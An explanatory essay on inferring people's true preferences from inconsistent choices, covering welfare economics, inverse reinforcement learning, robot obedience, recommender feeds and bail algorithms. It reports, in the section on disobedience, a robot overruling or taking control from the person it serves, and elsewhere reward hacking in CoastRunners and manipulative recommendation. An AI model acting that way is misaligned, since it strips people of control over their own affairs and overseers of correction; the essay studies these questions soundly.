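
In *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (2022), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev trace the dispute to four axioms about how a person's choices relate to her welfare. Here, a "context" is any feature of the situation that affects her choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to her welfare. The definitions below follow their later paper, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025).

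| Axiom | What it requires | What it implies for Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | x is better for a person than y only if he chooses x over y in at least one context, and it must be better if he does so in every context. | Either food could be better, since he chooses each of them in some context. |
| Behavioural context-independence | His choices are the same in every context. | It is false of him. |
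| Normative context-independence | What is better for him is the same in every context. | Cake is always better or fruit is always better. |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, whatever he chooses is better for him. | Cake is better when cake is in front, and fruit when fruit is. |

If a person's choices never varied with context, individualism would imply the other two axioms about welfare, and economists could infer her welfare from her choices. But Joe's choices vary with the display, so consumer sovereignty implies that his welfare does too. Normative context-independence rules this out, and an economist has to give up one of these two axioms. Purifiers keep context-independence, which leaves them with two possible rankings, both consistent with individualism. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that there might be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices.

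They call this an impossibility result, which makes it sound more formidable than it is. The clash between the two axioms follows almost immediately from their definitions, and the conclusion about a general method is only tentative. It is still useful to see that Joe's choices can't tell the economist which axiom to keep. (Computer scientists have proved a related result about inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour.)

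Counting how often Joe chooses each food doesn't reliably show which is best for him. If he takes fruit under seven of ten layouts, that count depends on which layouts the cafeteria happens to use. With three foods, the counts can also form a circle, as with the flats. Suppose one layout leads Joe to rank cake above fruit above yoghurt, another fruit above yoghurt above cake, and a third yoghurt above cake above fruit. Two of the three layouts then put cake above fruit, two put fruit above yoghurt, and two put yoghurt above cake. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev compare a person's contexts to the voters in an election. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless a single voter always gets their way, which for Joe would mean letting one layout decide.

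### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers have developed a similar idea in theories of well-being. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error. In one of his examples, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him feel worse. If he understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

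The idealised person in this account acts as an adviser to the actual person. A fully informed Joe would have no use for a nutritionist, so if we copied his desires, we'd conclude that seeing one could do the actual Joe no good. But as an adviser, he can want the less informed Joe to see one.

David Sobel questioned in 1994 whether there could be such an adviser. To compare the lives open to a person, she would need to know what each is like to live, and descriptions may not be enough. She could live each life in turn, but some lives depend on ignorance of others. Growing up in a closed religious community is a different experience for someone who remembers a hundred other lives. She could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end, but Sobel doubted that a person who suddenly remembered so much would be fit to judge. She might even regard her ordinary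 self's life as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and think her ordinary self would be better off dead.

In 1995 Connie Rosati objected that so much information would change the adviser. What someone can appreciate depends on her temperament and values, so an adviser who could appreciate every possible life might have very little in common with the person she advises. It would then be unclear why the adviser's wishes should determine what is good for that person.

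A more modest adviser would know only the facts relevant to the choice, such as what is in the cake. That seems enough for the traveller, and it avoids most of Sobel and Rosati's worries. It helps less with Joe, because SuperReasoner already had all the facts and they didn't break the tie. Thoma thinks the purifiers' task is less problematic than Railton's in one respect, because they aim to correct only a person's failures to take the best means to her own ends. But they still have to identify those ends. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends informed preference theories against several objections, including the one about inner rational agents.

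### Valuing the opportunity to choose

Robert Sugden, one of the three economists who came up with SuperReasoner, would rather stop looking for Joe's true preference. Under the opportunity criterion he proposed in 2004, what matters is the range of options open to people. A counter with both cake and fruit offers Joe more than a counter with only one, whichever is in front. Sugden thinks of a responsible person as someone who treats her past, present and future actions as her own, whether or not she now approves of them. She may know that displays sway her and still want other people to respect her choices. Most welfare economists address their advice to an imaginary planner who looks after everyone, but Sugden addresses his to citizens, who employ public officials as their agents.

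By this criterion, people lose nothing when they use their opportunities badly. A saver who sells at the bottom of every crash has had the same opportunities as one who holds on and retires in comfort. Suppose that in a calm month the first saver asks her pension provider to block sales during a crash. The block she asked for would leave her with fewer options, and so with less opportunity by this measure. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev raise the similar case of drug users who recognise their own failures of self-control.

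They also worry about manipulation. A baker may put her nicest cakes in the window, and a supermarket may pump a scent through its aisles to change shoppers' moods. Both leave every option open, so the criterion gives no clear way to separate acceptable salesmanship from trickery. Thoma (2020) argues that Sugden's criticisms of purification don't justify such a radical alternative. An economist who accepts those criticisms could instead use Bernheim and Rangel's rule to measure welfare where choices agree and leave the rest unranked. Thoma points out that the rule has still produced recommendations, for example on default settings in pension plans.

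### Starting from the errors

In their 2025 paper, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find no consensus on how to infer welfare from inconsistent choices. Besides the methods of Bernheim and Rangel, the purifiers, and Sugden, they review two others. In one, Glenn Harrison and Don Ross estimate a person's attitude to risk from simple choices in a laboratory, where she has fewer distractions, and use the estimate to judge her choices of insurance or investments. They see the economist as a consultant to a client who has agreed to this. An adviser could do the same for the saver before the next crash. But the laboratory is also a context that could affect her choices, and she might care about losses differently when they are real.

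Kahneman's method ignores choices and adds up a person's pleasure and pain from moment to moment. Anyone using it has to decide that this total matters more than how the person remembers the experience, and Kahneman later came to doubt that it does. People's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about, so Joe's answers about how satisfied he is could be inconsistent, just as his choices are.

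Lecouteux and Mitrouchev recommend that economists work more on explaining what makes a choice an error and less on defining welfare in advance. They distinguish what influences a person's choice, what she knows about, and what matters to her. For example, a voter may favour a candidate partly because the candidate appears everywhere on social media, without knowing that a team of supporters has inflated this visibility. If manipulation matters to the voter, his choice looks like an error. If he regards it as a normal part of campaigning, his choice may not be an error, and an economist who assumes that he must object is imposing her own standards. They propose a principle of consumer autonomy, a weaker version of consumer sovereignty meant to respect people's choices while still allowing for errors.

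The cafeteria director could at least try an approach like this by telling Joe that the display sways him and seeing what he does. If he asks her to keep the fruit in front, and still wants it there when he is hungry, she has a fairly good reason to leave it there. If he shrugs and keeps taking whatever is nearest, he may have no settled preference.

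## Can an AI system tell a person's mistakes from their aims?

The cafeteria director can talk to Joe, but an AI system may serve millions of people and, for most of them, have only a record of what they buy, click and sell. Computer scientists have therefore tried to automate the task of inferring a person's aims from her behaviour. Their main method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a numerical measure of what the system should achieve, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it.

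Researchers took up the method because good reward functions are hard to write. For example, a system learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles, crashing repeatedly, because this scored more points than finishing the course. A system could avoid such failures by copying people, but it would also copy their mistakes, and it would have nothing to copy in an unfamiliar situation. If it knew the saver's reward function, it could work out what she would want in a market new to both of them.

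Since nobody behaves perfectly, the method has to allow for error. The usual allowance is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that a person picks option c with a probability that rises with its utility U(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. Suppose β is 1 and she rates fund X two units above fund Y. She then picks X with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. An observer can run the calculation backwards. If he sees her pick X 88% of the time, he infers that she rates it about two units higher. (Developers make a similar assumption when they train language models on human raters' preferences.)

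The formula is a crude model of a person. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the true relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of the commonly used models, including this one.

### How an error comes to look like a preference

Noisy rationality allows for random slips but not for errors that always go the same way. Suppose the saver would do better by her own standards if she held her shares after a fall, but she sells because she expects every fall to continue. Her agent starts by assigning equal probability to two hypotheses, that she rates holding one unit above selling or the reverse. With β at 1, a sale has a probability of 27% if she prefers to hold and 73% if she prefers to sell, so each sale multiplies the odds that she prefers to sell by about 2.7.

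| What the agent observes | Probability it assigns to "she prefers to sell" |
|---|---|
| 1 sale | 73% |
| 5 sales | 99.3% |
| 10 sales | 99.995% |
| 7 holds and 3 sales | 1.8% |

In the last row, the saver wants to hold but makes a random mistake about three times in ten, and the agent correctly infers her preference. The saver in the other rows also wants to hold, but even if the agent had begun 95% confident of this, five sales would have left it 89% confident that she preferred to sell.

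The agent's predictions won't expose the mistake, because she sells after the next fall, as it expects. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that he underestimated the work. Noisy rationality gives no reason to prefer that explanation to its opposite, that he overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. If a system attributed his behaviour to a weakness for short-term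 pleasure, it might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

### Any aim fits any behaviour

A better system might avoid these errors by assuming less about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this cannot work without limit. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns what she wants into behaviour. Her behaviour is a policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

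p(R) = π

The observer wants to know the reward function R but sees only the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the whole policy and has nothing more to learn by watching. Even so, for any reward function, some planner turns that function into exactly this behaviour. A planner that ignores R and always produces π proves this, because R can then be anything. The observer therefore cannot work out R from π alone, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot work out the first one.

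At least three explanations fit the saver's habit of selling after every fall:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she plans | What would serve her aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fears losses and acts well on it | To avoid further losses, even if her pension ends up smaller | She sells because selling serves that aim | Selling |
| She wants returns and acts badly | The largest pension she can get | She wrongly expects every fall to continue | Holding |
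| She wants losses and acts perversely | To lose money | She always picks whatever serves her aim worst | Seeking out losses |

All three explanations predict the same sales, so her sales can't rule out even the last one, which nobody would believe. Asking her doesn't settle the matter either, because her answer is more behaviour to be explained. If she says she wants a large pension, someone defending the perverse explanation can add that she always says the opposite of what she wants.

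Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. Several reward functions may also fit a perfectly rational agent's behaviour in one environment, but an observer can narrow them down by watching the agent in others. If the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, watching it in more environments may not help.

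### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simplest theory, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the saver who wants to lose money.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can run one on the other and get the behaviour, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

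- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and succeeds every time.
- She wants only to avoid doing whatever she in fact does, and fails every time.

Each absurd explanation consists of a description of her behaviour plus a line or two of code. A believable explanation seems to need more, because it has to specify which errors she makes and how large they are. For example, it must include people's tendency to anchor on irrelevant numbers and also explain why this effect seems to be stronger when they price chocolate than when they price wine. Under a standard simplicity rule, every extra binary digit in the program halves an explanation's starting probability, so twenty extra digits would make the believable explanation about a million times less likely than the absurd ones.

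Preferring shorter programs also doesn't rule out the perverse saver, who wants losses. A programmer can turn the saver who fears losses into this one by reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back, which barely changes the program's length. The same sign reversal produced the pension agent that opposes its client in every choice and still satisfies every axiom of rational choice.

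Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, the absurd explanations are among the simplest and every explanation has a mirror image of similar length. They conjecture, but do not prove, that believable explanations are longer. In support, they point out that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that some people change their minds about which of the Allais choices is rational after hearing an argument, and that thousands of years of study have produced no simple recipe for inferring aims from behaviour. Even if the conjecture were false and the believable explanation were as short as any other, the proved result means that simplicity would give no reason to prefer it to its mirror image.

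Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three on the list but allows others like them. Resource rationality might in theory supply a planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and it would require assuming that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

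### How badly could the agent do?

The loss from guessing wrong is called regret, which is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy the agent follows, both measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If the true reward function could be anything, then whatever policy the agent follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

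Suppose the best and worst policies score 100 and 0 under the reward function that puts them furthest apart. An agent whose policy scores 70 has a regret of 30. If the true reward function is instead the exact negative, the worst policy becomes the best, still scoring 0, while the agent scores −70 and has a regret of 70. The two regrets always add up to 100, so at least one must be 50 or more. The agent can limit the larger regret to 50, the lowest possible value, by choosing a policy halfway between the extremes.

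For a pension agent, this would mean hedging between the possibility that its client wants to be comfortable and the possibility that the client wants to be ruined. No sensible adviser would give the two equal weight. The bound covers the worst case among all conceivable reward functions, however unlikely that case is. It no longer applies if the agent may rule out some reward functions as implausible.

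### How people read one another

The theorem also applies to human observers, yet people routinely judge one another's aims and errors, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which aims are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One might be that hardly anybody wants to be poor. The theorem therefore implies that someone has to supply an assumption that the saver's behaviour alone can't confirm, not that aims are unknowable or that she has none. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is don't settle what ought to be.

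People agree because they share assumptions, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. If two neighbours both say that the saver panicked, they may just be making the same guess. Economists who purify preferences also rely on such assumptions.

Evidence from a person's brain might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one possible hand, four tens, would beat her. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the four tens. These opposite aims lead to the same move, but an observer could tell them apart by seeing whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer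 would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and interpreting brain activity requires its own assumptions.

### Building the errors into the model

Before the theorem appeared, Evans and colleagues had tried to supply assumptions directly by writing known human errors into the planner. One was hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. She values $100 now at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days further off, she values them at 3.23 and 3.44 and prefers to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes, she switches to the $100.

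They applied the model to a simulated person who eats at a doughnut shop on two days and at a vegetarian café on a third. Counting visits suggests that she prefers doughnuts, but on the third day she took a longer route to the café when the shorter one would have led her past a doughnut shop. That detour makes more sense if she prefers the café and knows she would give in to temptation than if she prefers doughnuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she prefers it.

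That is a cautious inference, and the human judges' majority is within the margin of error of an even split. The test also measures whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether either are correct. In the later theorem's terms, the judges supplied the normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human guesses as a priority for further work.

A modeller who writes errors in by hand has to know which errors people make. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of decision-maker moving through small mazes containing rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, others were short-sighted or over- or underconfident, and half added random noise. A neural network had to infer both how each one planned and what its goals were. To get round the theorem, the researchers assumed that each decision-maker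 plans the same way in similar mazes. They added a second assumption, either by giving the network the true rewards in some of the mazes or by starting its search from a nearly perfect planner.

They scored each method by how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred aims:

| Method | Share of the available reward, averaged over all 12 |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
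| Assume noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with the rewards known in some mazes | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a nearly perfect one | 86% |
| Learn the planner from scratch | 3% |

The last row is close to what one would expect from the theorem. The network that learned from scratch recovered almost nothing about what the decision-makers wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. For the decision-maker that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the next best method. A company that chose the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have chosen the one that recovered the least about what its users wanted.

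Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because a neural network plans imprecisely. When they replaced it with exact calculation, they recovered 98% of the reward from the perfect decision-maker, compared with about 87% using the network. Their assessment seems too harsh, because the exact method recovered only about 9% from two of the noisy decision-makers and averaged 72% over all 12, well below the network. The more serious limitation is that every decision-maker was simulated. Real people may also plan differently in different tasks, which would break the assumption that made learning possible.

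### Can errors be informative?

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that an irrational person's preferences are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. Suppose someone always picks the better of two funds. Her choices reveal which one she prefers but not by how much. If she were noisily rational with β at 1, she would pick a slightly better fund (by 0.4 units) 60% of the time and a much better one (by 3 units) 95% of the time, so a long record of her choices would also reveal the strength of her preference.

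Short-sightedness can also help reveal a person's aims. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching the short-sighted driver gave an observer about half of the missing information about her aims, while watching the far-sighted driver gave almost none. In simpler simulated tasks, nearly every kind of irrationality that Chan and colleagues tried could make a person's aims easier to infer, if the observer modelled it correctly.

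Without that condition, the results were much worse. An observer who mistook a systematically biased person for a noisily rational one could end up further from the truth than one who ignored the person's behaviour and kept an initial guess. Getting the type of bias right was often enough, even if its size was wrong. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function. Checking the inference on real people would require first finding out what they wanted, which is the problem the inference was meant to solve.

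If a roughly correct model of a person is the best anyone can hope for, it matters how quickly small errors in the model become large errors about her aims. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, a model can be arbitrarily close to her real behaviour and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. The proof relies on a contrived person whose oddities occur at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, and Hong and colleagues doubt such a person is likely in practice.

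Their reassuring result requires that behaviour respond smoothly to aims. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less inclined to pick vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't bring her back to vanilla. The expected error then obeys

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

where c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error about aims. With c at 0.5 and a model error of 0.01, the limit is 0.04. The condition can fail even in a simple navigation task, but in simulated tasks and with data from human players, small errors in the model did not cause large errors about rewards.

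This supports efforts to build better models of human error, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The proof assumes that the data would single out the right reward function if the model of behaviour were correct. The model's error is the difference between what a person does and what the model predicts from her true aims, so nobody can measure it without already knowing those aims.

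A person's errors may also shrink as she gains experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They prove that certain methods will recover her preferences to a guaranteed standard if she learns in some ways, but that no such guarantee is possible if she learns in others. An observer might therefore learn less about a young saver's aims from how she acts in her first few market crashes than from how she acts in later ones, if she does learn from them.

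### When should the agent disobey?

A person's latest order may conflict with the aims an AI system has inferred for her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and three colleagues, compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. Milli and her colleagues conclude that a robot with a perfect model of the person can always do better than a blindly obedient one.

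The advantage comes from pooling her orders. Suppose the saver faces the same kind of decision five times and gives the wrong order 20% of the time, at random. An obedient agent is then wrong 20% of the time, while an agent that follows the majority of her five orders is wrong about 6% of the time. But if a bias makes her give the wrong order 80% of the time, the obedient agent is wrong 80% of the time and the one that follows the majority is wrong 94% of the time. Disobedience helps when her errors are random or when the agent has modelled her bias correctly, but otherwise it can make things worse.

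The robot's behavior also depends on its list of what she might care about. If the list leaves out something that matters to her, the robot obeys less than it should. A pension agent whose list included returns and fees but not sleepless nights would overrule the saver too often. If the list includes irrelevant things, the robot obeys more, but still does better than a blindly obedient one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* recommends erring on the side of a longer list. According to the paper, a robot that estimates her aims in the standard way should nearly always obey her first order, so if it is inclined not to, its list is probably missing something.

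Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more worrying conclusion from the same argument. If a robot serves a person best by ignoring her irrational orders, it might serve her even better by taking control away from her. As they acknowledge, their framework doesn't include her right to run her own life, so it gives no reason to object unless someone adds autonomy to her aims.

### Telling an AI system or showing it

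People can now describe their aims to an AI system in ordinary words, which might make it unnecessary to infer those aims from behaviour. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with 267 American adults. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them, and later made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, predicted the new choices from the participant's first 13, and another copy predicted them from the written instructions. Participants had reason to take the task seriously because their bonus could depend on a decision by either copy.

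| What the agent received | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her earlier choices | 73% |

Earlier choices were a better guide than the written instructions, but by less than half a question out of 13. Two well-chosen questions were enough to match the instructions. A standard economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk from the same 13 choices scored 75%, about the same as the agent that saw those choices.

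The instructions seem to have fallen short because people found their preferences hard to put into words. They wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude's versions averaged 1,546 and closed most of the gap. The problem was worse for people who made Allais-type choices. Each such reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for an agent with written instructions, but by only 2.6 points for an agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which they can express through choices without having to explain them.

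Participants were also poor judges of which agent understood them. When asked to pick one to decide for them, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate agent, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most participants chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. This is a problem for any scheme that lets users choose how to delegate.

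However, the experiment scored agents against people's own choices, so an agent would lose marks for correcting a mistake, and its score does not measure how well it serves the person. Someone who wrote "always take the higher average payout" and then failed to do so may have stated her aim correctly. People's choices and their written instructions conflicted fairly often, with the two Claude agents disagreeing on 25% of the questions. A third agent, given both the choices and the instructions, sided with the instructions in 67% of those cases. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, the figure was 49%. So whether an agent gives more weight to a person's behaviour or to her words may depend on which company's model she uses.

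### What people click and what they want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, have relied on behaviour for years. Many rank items by expected engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent. In an article on what users want, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan ask what would happen if a platform wanted to make its users happy but could observe only their engagement. In their model, each user has an impulsive side that reaches for the next item and a reflective side that cares whether the time was well spent. A long visit could mean that the reflective side is getting a lot out of the platform, or that the impulsive side can't stop.

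Suppose a user spends 20 minutes on one feed, and each minute is worth one unit more to her than what she would otherwise have done. She gains 20 units. She spends an hour on another feed, where each minute is worth half a unit less than the alternative, so she loses 30. A platform that compares the feeds by time spent will pick the one that harms her. If it keeps changing the feed to increase time spent, she may eventually realise what is happening and quit, so engagement would rise steadily and then collapse. But higher engagement can also come from better content that benefits her, so the platform needs other evidence to tell which is happening.

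Milli and other colleagues looked for such evidence on Twitter. In an audit of the site's ranking algorithm, they asked users about posts the algorithm had selected for them and posts they would have seen in a plain newest-first feed. The algorithm showed them more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said such posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. Clicks were therefore a poor guide to what these users said they wanted to read about politics.

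In the lottery experiment, by contrast, choices were a slightly better guide than words. The two results are compatible because the experiment tested how well choices and words predict what people will choose, while the audit tested whether what people engage with matches what they say they want. The settings also differ, since a person answering a lottery question has time to think and little to tempt her, while a feed encourages her to react at once. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a system can create the behaviour it learns from. It might show someone a manipulative advertisement, see her buy the product, and conclude that she likes it.

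Milli and her colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, in which people see mostly their own side's views. A user may sincerely want to see less of her opponents and still benefit from knowing what they think, so a feed that followed her stated wishes could be bad for her too.

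## Where outcomes can be measured, do people or algorithms decide better?

A platform has no record of whether an hour on its feed was good for the user. Decisions that depend on a forecast are easier to check, because later events show whether the forecast was right. Bail is the best-studied example. Police in the United States make more than 10 million arrests a year, and soon after many of them a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on what the defendant would probably do if released, such as skip the trial or commit another crime.

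Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict whether defendants in New York City would miss a court date and compared it with the judges. In their simulations, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates. The paper calls this outcome "crime", but it covers only missed court dates, the one risk New York law told judges to consider.

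The data covered 758,027 defendants who were arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and needed a decision about release. According to the 2017 working paper version, the algorithm was a set of decision trees that sorted defendants by their current charge, criminal record and age. It did not use race. The researchers trained it on some cases and tested it on others.

For every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed 264 and released 736, of whom about 112 (15.2%) missed a court date. At best, the simulated algorithm would reduce the number who missed a date from 112 to about 84 without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed from 264 to about 153 without more missed dates.

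### The missing outcomes

Judges' decisions differed most visibly from the algorithm's predictions for the riskiest 1% of defendants. The algorithm predicted a 62.6% chance that these defendants would miss a court date, but judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date.

Predicting what jailed defendants would have done if released is harder, because they had no chance to miss a court date. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge notices that 60 have brought relatives to court and releases those 60, and six later miss a date. The algorithm has no data on relatives, so it applies the same 10% rate to the other 40 and predicts that four would have missed one. The true number might be 16. A simulation would then make releasing all 40 look much safer than it would be.

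Kleinberg and colleagues avoid part of this problem by first asking what would happen if judges jailed more people. When an algorithm picks someone to jail whom a judge released, the court records show what that person went on to do. The test required judges who differed in strictness but heard similar cases. New York's courts met this requirement because cases largely go to whichever judge is working that day. The researchers compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no sign that stricter judges got different kinds of defendants.

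Stricter judges jail some lower-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. If they ranked defendants by risk as the algorithm does, they would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge releases. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the extra people they jailed, compared with the most lenient fifth, from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

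| How the extra defendants are chosen | Rise in the jailing rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| As the stricter judges chose them | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| By predicted risk, for the same fall in missed dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| By predicted risk, for the same rise in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

All the figures use the most lenient fifth of judges as the baseline. By this measure, slightly more than half of the jailing beyond that baseline achieved nothing.

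In the simulations behind the 24.7% and 41.9% figures, the algorithm also releases people whom judges jailed. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files, which is the step that goes wrong in the example of the relatives. They therefore also calculated a worst case, in which every jailed defendant would have offended if released. Even then, the algorithm reduced crime by at least 14.4%, or jailing by at least 18.5%. These gains are much smaller, especially for jailing, but they remain because the most lenient judges jailed few people, so most of their defendants' outcomes are known, and other judges' defendants were similar.

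### What else might judges want?

An algorithm that reduces missed court dates might worsen something else that judges care about, such as racial equality, since a criminal record can be correlated with race even if the algorithm isn't given race as an input. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this and found that a suitable ranking could reduce crime, jailing and racial disparities in jailing all at once.

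The simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including the most violent, because people likely to miss a court date also tend to be likely to offend again. This counts against the other possibility, that judges accept more missed court dates because they care most about preventing violent crime. When the researchers trained the algorithm to predict murder, rape and robbery directly, the simulated policy reduced those crimes by 57.3% with no more people in jail.

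They repeated the study with 151,461 defendants charged with serious crimes in 40 large urban counties across the country. Judges in most of those counties, unlike judges in New York, are supposed to consider public safety as well as missed court dates. The gains were smaller but still substantial, with either 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing.

These tests cover only the aims that the researchers thought of and could measure. A judge might release a man because he would lose his job in jail, and the data would not record that reason. An algorithm could predict reoffending perfectly and still give worse sentences, because judges also weigh remorse, deterrence and what the offender deserves. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore say that their method would be misleading for sentencing. They chose bail partly because the law leaves little room there for such aims.

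Judges also see things that the algorithm doesn't, such as a defendant's manner in court. To test whether this helps them, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the file alone, then released defendants in order, starting with those it predicted judges were most likely to release. This did much better than the real judges, though it should have done worse if what judges notice in court were useful. Averaging may be part of the explanation. The second algorithm learns what judges usually do with a given kind of defendant and leaves out the mood or hunch behind any one decision, much as an average of many underwriters' premiums leaves out each underwriter's noise.

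### Can any judge be proved wrong?

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses a more demanding test that gives the judges every benefit of the doubt about their aims. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with all the judges pooled together. Rambachan argues that this comparison shows mistakes only if all judges have the same aims, apply them to every defendant, and learn equally useful things in court. He drops these assumptions and examines each judge separately.

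A simple version of the judge's problem has two costs. Jailing someone does harm J, and a missed court date does harm F. If the judge thinks that a defendant has a probability p of missing a date, releasing him has an expected cost of p × F. She should therefore jail him when

p > J / F

The ratio J / F is her cut-off. It is higher for a judge who thinks jail is much worse than a missed court date and lower for one who is more worried about missed dates. The data can't show that either judge is wrong.

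If the cut-off may also differ from one defendant to the next, no pattern of decisions can count against the judge. Suppose she jails people with clean records whose risk is 20% and releases people with long records whose risk is 40%. This would be rational if her cut-off were 10% for the first group and 50% for the second, perhaps because she thinks jail does more harm to people with chaotic lives. Her decisions are also always defensible if we assume nothing about what the people she jailed would have done if released, since she may have noticed something that made them certain to flee. This is a courtroom example of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for aims in general.

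To make progress, researchers have to assume that certain facts do not affect the judge's aims. They often assume, for example, that a judge might treat defendants of different races differently because she is prejudiced, but that a history of missed court dates matters to her only as evidence of risk. Under this assumption, she must use the same cut-off for all defendants of the same race.

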